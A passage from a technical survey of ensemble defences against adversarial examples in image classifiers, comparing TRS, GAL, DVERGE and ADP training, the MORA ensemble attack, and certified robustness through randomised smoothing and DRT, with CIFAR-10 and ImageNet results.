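ADP (Pang et al., 2019) rewards an ensemble when its base models assign different probabilities to the wrong labels, so it acts on outputs rather than gradients. GAL (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) penalises the cosine between the input gradients of every pair of base models. DVERGE (2020) creates images that mislead one base model and trains the others to label them correctly, so it closely resembles adversarial training.

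### The TRS training method

TRS training adds a penalty for each pair of base models to the usual loss. For models $F$ and $G$ and a training image $x$ with its true label, the penalty is

$$\lambda_a\,|S(x)| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le r}\Big(\|\nabla\ell_F(\hat x)\|_2+\|\nabla\ell_G(\hat x)\|_2\Big),$$

where $S(x)$ is the cosine between the two gradients, and $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ are weights.

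The absolute value makes zero the best cosine. GAL omits it and so favours a cosine of −1, where any small change to the input that lowers one model's loss raises the other's. *TRS* rejects this because the two models would then contradict each other. The upper bound would also favour opposite gradients, so the absolute value is there to protect accuracy and doesn't follow from the theorem.

The other term penalises the longest gradients near the image. For each batch of training images, the algorithm

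1. computes the cosine for every pair of base models,
2. takes six gradient steps to find a nearby point where a pair's gradients are long,
3. adds the average penalty over all pairs to the average cross-entropy, and
4. updates the weights of all the base models.

The radius $r$ grows steadily during training. Training is slow, with one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data taking 1,292 seconds, compared with 350 for DVERGE, 139 for GAL and 33 for ADP.

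*TRS* calls the second term a smoothness loss, but the term controls $B$ directly and β only indirectly. If no gradient near an image is longer than $m$, two gradients there can differ by at most $2m$, but that change can happen over an arbitrarily short distance. In a ReLU network, β stays infinite regardless of $m$.

The term limits how much a step within the neighbourhood can raise a model's loss to at most $m$ times the step's length. This protects each base model separately, whether or not the others have similar gradients, so it would be a reasonable defence for a single network too.

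The cosine term also differs from its counterpart in the theorem. It covers training images with their true labels, while $S_{\max}$ is a maximum over every possible input and label.

### The 2021 results

*TRS* tested ensembles of three small ResNet-20 networks. In the main black-box test, the attacker used ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight models as surrogates and made 18 attempts on each image. The defender failed on an image if any attempt succeeded. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three limits on how much the attacker could change each pixel, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

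| Training | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 91.6% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 74.6% | 39.1% | 11.3% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 83.3% | 49.8% | 14.4% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 82.3% | 65.8% | 45.5% |

TRS training lowered clean accuracy by 7.4 points. It did slightly worse than DVERGE at the smallest budget but substantially better at larger ones.

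The surrogates in this test all had ordinary training, so the result probably overstates the ensemble's robustness to transfer attacks. In the *LOTOS* experiments, clipping the target helped much less when the attacker also clipped the surrogates. TRS training also makes gradients smaller, so an attacker who trained surrogates with TRS might do much better.

*TRS* also tried three attacks designed to transfer well, with a budget of 0.05. These were weaker than the 18 attempts. DVERGE kept between 32% and 38% accuracy against them, compared with 14.4% in the main test.

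White-box attacks were much more damaging. Under 50-step PGD, the TRS ensemble's accuracy was 50.5% at a budget of 0.01 and 15.1% at 0.02 (about five brightness levels out of 255). DVERGE's accuracy was 37.1% and 10.5% at the same budgets.

### What each penalty contributes

The paper's ablation, which trains ensembles with one penalty at a time, is more informative about orthogonality. The FGSM attack takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, and the CW attack balances the size of the change to the input against the attack's success instead of keeping the change within a fixed budget.

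| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Cosine penalty alone | Gradient-length penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 35.0% | 9.3% | 24.9% |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.0% | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| CW | 17.6% | 43.0% | 58.1% |

With the cosine penalty alone, the ensemble resists a single large step on 35% of images, but 50 small steps fool it on every image, even when the total perturbation allowed is a quarter as large. This pattern usually means that the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide for the attack. The penalty applies only at the training images, so a network could satisfy it by bending its loss sharply there while leaving the gradients a short distance away mostly unchanged. *TRS* plots the labels around test images and shows very jagged boundaries for GAL, which fits this explanation.

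Adding the cosine penalty to the gradient-length penalty improved accuracy under PGD by only 1.3 points. *TRS* repeated its random-start attacks ten times on the same ensemble and found little variation, but results could vary more between training runs. The gain was larger on handwritten digits (4.4 points) and against CW on CIFAR-10 (15 points), so the cosine penalty may be useful in some settings.

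Searching the neighbourhood of each training image for long gradients mattered more. When the researchers kept the cosine penalty but penalised gradient length only at the image itself, accuracy under PGD was 0.5%.

A stronger cosine penalty didn't reliably help either. On the digits, multiplying its weight by five with the other settings fixed lowered accuracy under PGD in two comparisons (from 85% to 70% and from 63% to 58%) and raised it in the other two (from 57% to 80% and from 82.6% to 82.9%). The main results use the best of these eight ensembles.

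There is no comparison with a single network trained with the gradient-length penalty, so we can't tell how much of the 13.8% comes from using an ensemble.

Adding TRS training to adversarial training raised the ensemble's accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.02 from 76.1% to 76.6%, counting only images it labelled correctly before the attack. TRS training alone kept about 17% on the same measure. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination gained 2.3 points at a budget of 0.01 and lost 2 points against FGSM at 0.04.

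The result was very different in one black-box test on the digits, with a perturbation budget of 0.4, twice that used in adversarial training. Accuracy was 8.1% with adversarial training alone, 86.4% with TRS training alone and 98.5% with both. TRS training can therefore help a lot against perturbations larger than those used in adversarial training, but these results don't separate the effect of its cosine penalty from that of its gradient-length penalty.

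### One perturbation against several orthogonal gradients

The first-order formula explains why orthogonality does so little. Suppose that $N$ base models have losses that are linear over the attacker's step, with gradients of equal length $g$ in orthogonal directions $u_1,\dots,u_N$. An attacker who knows all of them can choose

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt N}\,(u_1+\dots+u_N).$$

This perturbation has length ε and a component of $\varepsilon/\sqrt N$ along each $u_i$, so it raises every model's loss by $g\varepsilon/\sqrt N$. That is a fraction $1/\sqrt N$ of the increase that a perturbation of the same length can achieve against one model: 71% for two models, 58% for three and 35% for eight. For two models, the component along each $u_i$ is the $0.71\varepsilon$ from the proof of the upper bound.

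No perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can have a component larger than $\varepsilon/\sqrt N$ along all $N$ gradients, because its smallest component is at most the average, which is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt N$. But the attacker rarely needs the full effect on each model, and fooling all $N$ takes a perturbation only $\sqrt N$ times as long as fooling one. If a perturbation of length 0.1 fools each model separately, one of length 0.17 fools three together and one of length 0.28 fools eight. On CIFAR-10, even a per-pixel budget of 0.01 allows a length of 0.55.

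Orthogonality adds even less if some models are harder to fool than others. If fooling model $i$ alone takes a perturbation of length $d_i$, the combined perturbation has length $\sqrt{d_1^2+\dots+d_N^2}$. For lengths of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, that is 0.33, barely more than the 0.3 needed to fool the hardest model alone.

Ordinary training also leaves little similarity to remove. If every pair of gradients has cosine $c$, the fraction becomes

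$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}} .$$

Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.14 between the gradients of two ordinary networks. Against three models with that cosine, the attacker achieves 65% of the full effect, and making the gradients orthogonal lowers this to 58%. Only strongly negative cosines would make a large difference. At $c=-0.5$, no perturbation raises all three losses, but TRS training avoids such contradictory gradients.

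Orthogonality is an even less reliable guide under per-pixel budgets, which the experiments use. The gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are orthogonal, but the perturbation $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ has its full effect on both models. With $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are also orthogonal, an attacker can achieve at most half the full effect on both models at once. For gradients with many independent, normally distributed components, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the summed gradient again achieves about $1/\sqrt N$ of the full effect on each model.

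An attacker can fool an ensemble without fooling every base model. Suppose there are two labels, and after the attack three base models give the true label probabilities of 5%, 70% and 70%. The ensemble averages these to 48%, so it is wrong even though two of its three members are right. In this case the attacker can aim the whole perturbation at the weakest model, and it doesn't have to transfer to the other two.

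Low transfer between pairs of base models doesn't establish that an ensemble is robust. *TRS* attacked each base model separately and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the others. Transfer was low for TRS and DVERGE, but not for GAL, despite its cosine penalty. These tests only cover attacks made from a single base model, but a white-box attacker can use all of them.

Orthogonality doesn't necessarily help more against a black-box attacker, who can't compute the combined perturbation. Suppose that the ensemble averages raw scores, that these are linear over the step, and that the surrogate's gradient has cosine $c$ with each base model's gradient. A step along the surrogate's gradient then moves each base model's score, and therefore their average, by $\varepsilon g c$. For a given $c$, this shift is the same whether or not the base models' gradients are orthogonal to each other.

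Orthogonal gradients matter only because they limit how large $c$ can be. One direction can't have a cosine above $1/\sqrt N$ (0.58 for three models) with all $N$ orthogonal gradients at once. Gradient cosines between separately trained networks are usually well below that already. To a first approximation, TRS training's black-box results must therefore come from smaller gradients or poorer alignment with the attacker's surrogates, not from orthogonality among the base models.

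### Attacks designed for ensembles

Ordinary white-box attacks can make a diverse ensemble look more robust than it is. In *MORA* (2022), Yu, Gao and Xu identify two causes. First, when a base model is very confident, its probabilities barely change with the input, so it contributes little to the gradient of the averaged probabilities that the attacker uses. Second, when the base models' gradients point in different directions, their sum may be small or lead the attack in the wrong direction.

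Their attack, also called MORA, weights each base model at every step according to how much the ensemble's lead for the true label depends on that model's lead. With two labels and averaged probabilities, the weight is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the true label. A model at 60% gets about 24 times the weight of one at 99%. Once a model is wrong, its weight drops to zero. The attack applies these weights to the raw scores, whose gradients don't vanish when a model is confident, and mixes the result with the ensemble's own output.

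The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a per-pixel budget of 0.01 for ensembles that average probabilities. The MORA column is for a version of the attack that also targets each wrong label in turn.

| Training | Base models | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.9% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| ADP | 8 | 93.5% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| GAL | 3 | 89.4% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
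| GAL | 8 | 92.5% | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 92.0% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.7% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| TRS (retrained) | 3 | 70.0% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| TRS (retrained) | 8 | 73.0% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% |

Yu and colleagues trained new models for the TRS rows with the official code because they had no trained ones to download. The new models were much worse than the originals, with clean accuracy of 70.0% instead of 86.7% and accuracy under PGD of 14.0% instead of 50.5%. The stronger attack explains only the further fall from 14.0% to 7.6%. It might also have roughly halved the original ensemble's accuracy, but we can't tell from this experiment.

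Of the defences in the table, GAL comes closest to testing gradient diversity without smoothing. An ensemble of three GAL models keeps almost no accuracy, but an ensemble of eight keeps 27.4%, so the number of base models can matter, which is consistent with the $\sqrt N$ argument. DVERGE does best by a wide margin, and its training is the most similar to adversarial training. When *MORA* doubles the perturbation budget to 0.02, the accuracy of most defences falls to nearly zero.

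The way an ensemble combines its models affects both how robust it is and how robust it appears. For three DVERGE models attacked with PGD, averaging probabilities gives 44.5% accuracy, compared with 38.0% for averaging raw scores. Under MORA the order reverses, with 25.3% for probabilities and 36.8% for raw scores, so a designer who relied on PGD would have picked the weaker ensemble.

Yu and colleagues also counted how many base models an attack had to fool to defeat the ensemble. With eight models, fooling three was often enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and fooling two was often enough when it averaged raw scores. Majority voting, which requires the attacker to fool about half the models, was usually the least robust of the three methods.

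For DVERGE models that also had adversarial training, adding base models made the ensemble slightly less robust. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy under attack fell from 42.7% with three models to 39.4% with eight, while clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that adversarially trained classifiers tend to be sensitive to the same parts of an image. This could explain why adding models didn't improve robustness, but it doesn't explain why robustness fell.

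### Training settings and separate data

Later defences such as DRIFT and LOTOS are still designed to make models respond to different directions. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* gets a similar effect without a penalty, by changing ordinary training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

In its per-model version of the upper bound, the study replaces each β with the largest local curvature over the data. This value can be smaller than β, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold. The conclusions therefore rest on the study's measurements.

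Those measurements concern the angle between the gradients of the attacker's surrogate and the target, which affects transfer directly. For targets trained at high learning rates, the median cosine similarity with a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 was about 0.25. As the target's learning rate fell, the median approached zero and the target's local curvature rose.

The transfer attack used ten surrogates trained with default settings. The query attack, Square Attack, changed random square patches and used up to 500 queries to check the target's scores. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 networks, with ensembles that average raw scores.

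| Target | Learning rate | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One model | 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Seven models, same data | 0.1 | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| Seven models, same data | 0.001 | 92% | 28% | 35% |
| Three models, separate data | 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| Seven models, separate data | 0.1 | 86% | 63% | 41% |
| Seven models, separate data | 0.001 | 74% | 67% | 29% |

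An ensemble of seven models trained on the same data resisted transfer attacks no better than a single model. This fits the first-order argument, in which averaging doesn't weaken a perturbation that affects every base model equally. The ensemble did help against the query attack.

Splitting the training data among seven models had a much larger effect, raising accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 63% at the default learning rate. This is the study's strongest evidence that the way an ensemble's members are trained can make it resist transfer. But each model was trained on only a seventh of the data, and clean accuracy fell by 10 points.

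However, the attacker's surrogates stayed the same while the defender changed its training settings. An attacker who guessed the new settings could train surrogates with the same low learning rate or on similarly small samples. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, matching the surrogate's training to the target's greatly increased transfer.

The benefit was also smaller on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised a single model's accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but reduced its clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

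To balance robustness against the two attacks, the researchers searched 100 combinations of settings for each kind of target. The best ensemble of five models trained on separate CIFAR-10 data had 87% clean accuracy, 62% under the transfer attack and 44% under the query attack. The adversarially trained comparison model had 86%, 69% and 68% on the same measures. Training that model can take up to 40 GPU-hours, so tuning an ensemble may still appeal to a defender without that much compute.

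## Certified robustness for ensembles with diverse gradients

An ensemble's measured accuracy under attack can drop when someone invents a better attack, as MORA showed. A certificate rules this out for a given image by proving that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the prediction, whatever the attacker knows. A certificate for an ensemble covers the combined prediction, so the defender doesn't need to know how often attacks transfer between the base models.

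In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) proved that an ensemble is certifiably robust under certain conditions on its models' gradients and smoothness. These conditions require a finite smoothness constant β, which ReLU networks generally lack, so the researchers smooth the models first. Four of them also worked on *TRS*.

### Randomised smoothing

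Randomised smoothing replaces a single prediction with a vote. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the model on each copy and outputs the most common label. If that label wins a share $p$ of the vote, with $p$ above a half, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the outcome. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 80% gives a radius of 0.42 and a share of 99% gives 1.16. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the method works for any classifier without modification.

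*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains the formula by noting that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. The image must therefore move at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ before the label's share falls to a half. For a model with a flat decision boundary, this is the exact distance to the boundary.

Noise also limits curvature. Let $f$ be any confidence score between 0 and 1, and average it over the noise. The second derivative of the average along a unit direction $u$ is

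$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[f(x+\sigma z)\big((z\cdot u)^2-1\big)\Big],$$

where $z$ is standard normal noise. Yang and colleagues bound the two terms in the bracket separately. Each contributes at most $1/\sigma^2$, so the averaged score is β-smooth with $\beta = 2/\sigma^2$, even if the network itself has kinks or jumps. (Keeping the terms together gives $0.484/\sigma^2$, the best possible constant.) β here describes confidence scores and not the loss.

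### Conditions for a robust ensemble

For base model $j$, let the margin $m_j$ be its score for the true label minus its score for a particular wrong label, and let $w_j$ be its weight in the ensemble. The ensemble prefers the true label as long as $\sum_j w_j m_j$ is positive. Each margin is the difference of two β-smooth scores and is therefore 2β-smooth, so the second-order Taylor inequality limits how far the sum can fall. The prediction survives every perturbation shorter than $r$ if, for every wrong label,

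$$\Big\|\sum_j w_j\nabla m_j\Big\|_2 \;\le\; \frac1r\sum_j w_j m_j \;-\; \beta r\sum_j w_j .$$

This is the sufficient condition. The necessary condition is the same inequality with a plus sign before the last term. If the necessary condition fails for some wrong label, a step of length $r$ down the ensemble's gradient changes the prediction. When only the necessary condition holds, the theorem doesn't determine whether the ensemble is robust.

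The left-hand side is the length of the ensemble's gradient, which shrinks when the base models' gradients point in different directions. But the theorem doesn't require diversity, because three identical models satisfy the sufficient condition if their shared gradient is short enough. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that diverse gradients and large margins are sufficient and necessary for a robust ensemble.

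### Two base models

Suppose two equally weighted models both have margin $m$ and margin gradients of length $g$, with cosine $c$ between them. Their average gradient has length

$$\bar g = g\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} .$$

With β = 0, a single model is robust up to a radius of $m/g$, and the ensemble is robust up to $m/\bar g$. Orthogonal gradients therefore increase the radius by 41%. With curvature, the certified radius $R$ solves $\bar gR+\beta R^2=m$. The table shows the results for $m=0.6$ and $g=1$.

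| | Gradient length | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.218 |
| Two models, cosine 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.693 | 0.372 | 0.225 |
| Two models, cosine 0 | 0.71 | 0.849 | 0.399 | 0.233 |

For σ = 0.5, Yang and colleagues' constant gives β = 8 and the sharper constant gives about 2. The benefit of orthogonal gradients falls from 41% to 13% at β = 2 and to 7% at β = 8.

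The smoothing formula certifies a larger radius without using gradients. With two labels, a margin of 0.6 means an average score of 0.8, which certifies a radius of 0.42. The gradient condition with $\beta=2/\sigma^2$ certifies at most $0.71\sigma$, even with a margin of 1 and a gradient of zero.

Yang and colleagues also give a formula for how much two models gain over one. For equal weights and margins, it multiplies the gain above by a curvature penalty. With $\beta=2/\sigma^2$, this penalty cancels the benefit of orthogonal gradients unless the base models' radius is below about $0.29\sigma$.

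The formula is also wrong for strongly negative cosines. As the cosine approaches −1, the formula's radius grows without limit, but two opposite gradients cancel only if they are equally long. Below a cosine of −0.5, the guaranteed radius can at most double.

### How diverse gradients change the vote

Yang and colleagues certify their ensembles by averaging the base models' scores on each noisy copy of the input, recording the ensemble's label and applying the smoothing formula to the votes. They don't use the gradient condition because estimating the gradient of a smoothed model takes too many samples. Diverse gradients can therefore enlarge this certificate only by raising the winning label's share of the votes.

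Under a linear approximation, noise changes the average margin by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\bar g$, so the true label gets a share $\Phi(m/(\sigma\bar g))$ of the votes. Putting this share into the smoothing formula gives a radius of $m/\bar g$, the same as before. With $m=0.6$, $g=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the vote share rises from 88% for one model to 96% for two models with orthogonal gradients.

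Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, derive this effect statistically. If noise shifts the margins of $k$ models and the shifts have pairwise correlation $\zeta$, averaging the models multiplies the variance of the shift by $(1+\zeta(k-1))/k$. For linear models with gradients of equal length, $\zeta$ is the cosine similarity between gradients, and this factor is the square of the fraction derived earlier for an attack on several base models. Horváth and colleagues used no diversity penalty and found that networks trained the same way from different random seeds were diverse enough.

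An ensemble's gradient can also cancel without making it very robust. Levine and colleagues derived the largest radius certifiable from a smoothed model's score and gradient length. For σ = 0.5, a score of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.64 without gradient information, and a score of 0.8 certifies slightly less than that even with a gradient of zero. Wrong labels on two opposite sides of the image in input space are enough to make the gradient zero. The number of samples needed to estimate the gradient's length also grows with the number of pixels, or with its square root in the version from *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

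The order of smoothing and combining the models also matters. Yang and colleagues prove that if the defender smooths each base model first and then uses the prediction of the one with the most decisive vote, the certified radius is only the average of the largest and smallest individual radii. Two models with radii of 1.0 and 0.2 give 0.6, which is worse than using the better model alone.

### Diversity-regularised training

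Yang and colleagues turned their conditions into a training method called DRT. It starts from networks already trained on noisy images and continues training them with two penalties for each pair of base models:

$$\rho_1\,\|\nabla m_F+\nabla m_G\|_2 \;-\; \rho_2\,(m_F+m_G).$$

Each margin compares the true label with that model's strongest wrong label. The penalties apply only when both models label the noisy image correctly. TRS training penalises alignment and gradient length separately, but the first term here penalises both together, so it falls when the gradients get shorter or point in opposite directions.

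Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. The table gives results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ensembles of three ResNet-110 networks. SmoothAdv combines noise with adversarial training.

| Model | $r=0$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=1.0$ | $r=1.5$ | $r=2.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, noise only | 78.9% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
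| Three, noise only | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Three, DRT | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| One, SmoothAdv | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| Three, SmoothAdv | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Three, SmoothAdv and DRT | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

No single ensemble achieves all the results in a row, because each entry uses the method's best noise level for that radius. DRT's entries also use the best of many penalty weights, which favours it somewhat. The DRT ensemble that certified 24.9% of images at radius 1.5 labelled only 51.2% correctly at radius zero.

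The gains were smaller on ImageNet. With SmoothAdv, DRT raised certified accuracy at radius 2 from 28.2% for the plain ensemble to 30.4%, but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 55.2% to 49.8%.

### How much of the gain comes from combining models

Most of DRT's benefit remains when the defender uses just one of the trained networks, which surprised Yang and colleagues. At radius 1.5 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary smoothed network certified 13.6% of images, compared with 24.2% for a single network from a DRT ensemble and 24.9% for the whole ensemble. With SmoothAdv, the figures were 21.9%, 28.6% and 30.3%. This is probably because the penalties shorten each network's gradients and widen its margins, which would help a network even when used alone.

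Comparisons with earlier diversity methods fit this explanation. At the same radius, smoothed ensembles trained with GAL, which penalises only the cosine, had a certified accuracy of 15.4%, slightly below the plain ensemble's 15.9%. ADP reached 16.8%. DRT's gradient penalty alone gave 20.2%, and its margin penalty alone gave 17.2%.

MACER, which trains a single network to have a large certified radius, can also compete with DRT ensembles. With σ = 0.25, its average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.556, compared with 0.551 for the best DRT ensemble. With σ = 1, DRT's average was higher, at 0.868 compared with 0.792.

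Yang and colleagues describe the gain from plain ensembling as marginal, usually under 2 points, although their table shows a gain of 6 points at radius 1 for networks trained with noise only. Horváth and colleagues, who consider the gain substantial, used ten networks trained this way with σ = 0.5 and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.0% to 29.8% and the average certified radius by 21%. Three to five networks provided most of the improvement, as the variance formula predicts when the models' responses to noise are correlated.

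*CEAR* (2026) tests newer ways of combining smoothed models and finds that the gain over a single model depends on the radius. With σ = 0.5, a single smoothed model certified 92% of images at radius 0.5, and one of the CEAR ensembles certified 93%. At radius 1.5, the single model certified 39%, an older weighted ensemble 50%, and the CEAR ensemble 56%. No single method of combining the models was best in every case.

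Yang and colleagues compared averaging with using the prediction of the base model with the largest margin. In their theory, averaging is better when transfer between base models is low, and the largest-margin rule is better when transfer is high. On 1,000 real images, a measure of transfer only weakly predicted which rule was better, and the two rules had almost the same certified accuracy.

Adjusting the weights has helped more when the base models differ. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) reduced certified error by optimising the weights, but the best weights were nearly equal for models with the same architecture. For DRT ensembles, optimising the weights added at most 0.3 points.

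Combining robust models doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *Certifying ensembles*, Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023) derive exact conditions under which an ensemble of robust classifiers is more robust than every one of its members.

### What certificates avoid and what they cost

These certificates avoid several weaknesses of the transfer bounds. Each one applies to a single image, so an unusual input elsewhere can't make it vacuous. The certificates also hold against an attacker who knows every base model, and they require no assumption about a surrogate. However, they don't show how often attacks transfer between two models.

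If an ensemble accepts an input only when all its models agree, an attacker has to fool every model with the same perturbation, which is closer to joint transfer. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) notes that certifying any one member is then enough to certify the ensemble. But certifying members separately can greatly underestimate the ensemble's robustness when the members have different weaknesses, so the paper develops methods that certify them jointly.

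The certified radii are large enough to be useful against small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, one DRT ensemble with SmoothAdv certified 50.5% of images at radius 0.75, which is more than enough for a per-pixel budget of 0.01, and labelled 71.9% correctly at radius zero. The original TRS ensemble matched that 50.5% at the same budget, but only against PGD. (It used much smaller networks.)

Larger perturbations are harder to certify against. At radius 1.75, just large enough to cover the usual per-pixel budget of 8/255, the best ensemble certified only 24.1% of images. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. For a single network trained with noise only, accuracy at radius zero fell from 78.9% with σ = 0.25 to 48.9% with σ = 1. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness doesn't yet imply that a model is secure.

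Certification also takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, so an ensemble of three needs 300,000 network evaluations for each image. Each certificate still has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the votes are only a sample. Even if every copy gets the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$ at this sample size and confidence level. Training is less demanding. On CIFAR-10, DRT took 3.8 seconds per batch without adversarial training, compared with 6.4 seconds for SmoothAdv.

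Horváth and colleagues sped up certification by fixing the radius in advance and stopping early when a small sample was enough to decide. They also skipped the remaining networks whenever the first five agreed. For ten networks at radius 1, these changes made certification 24 times as fast, so certifying the whole ensemble took less time than certifying one network in the usual way.
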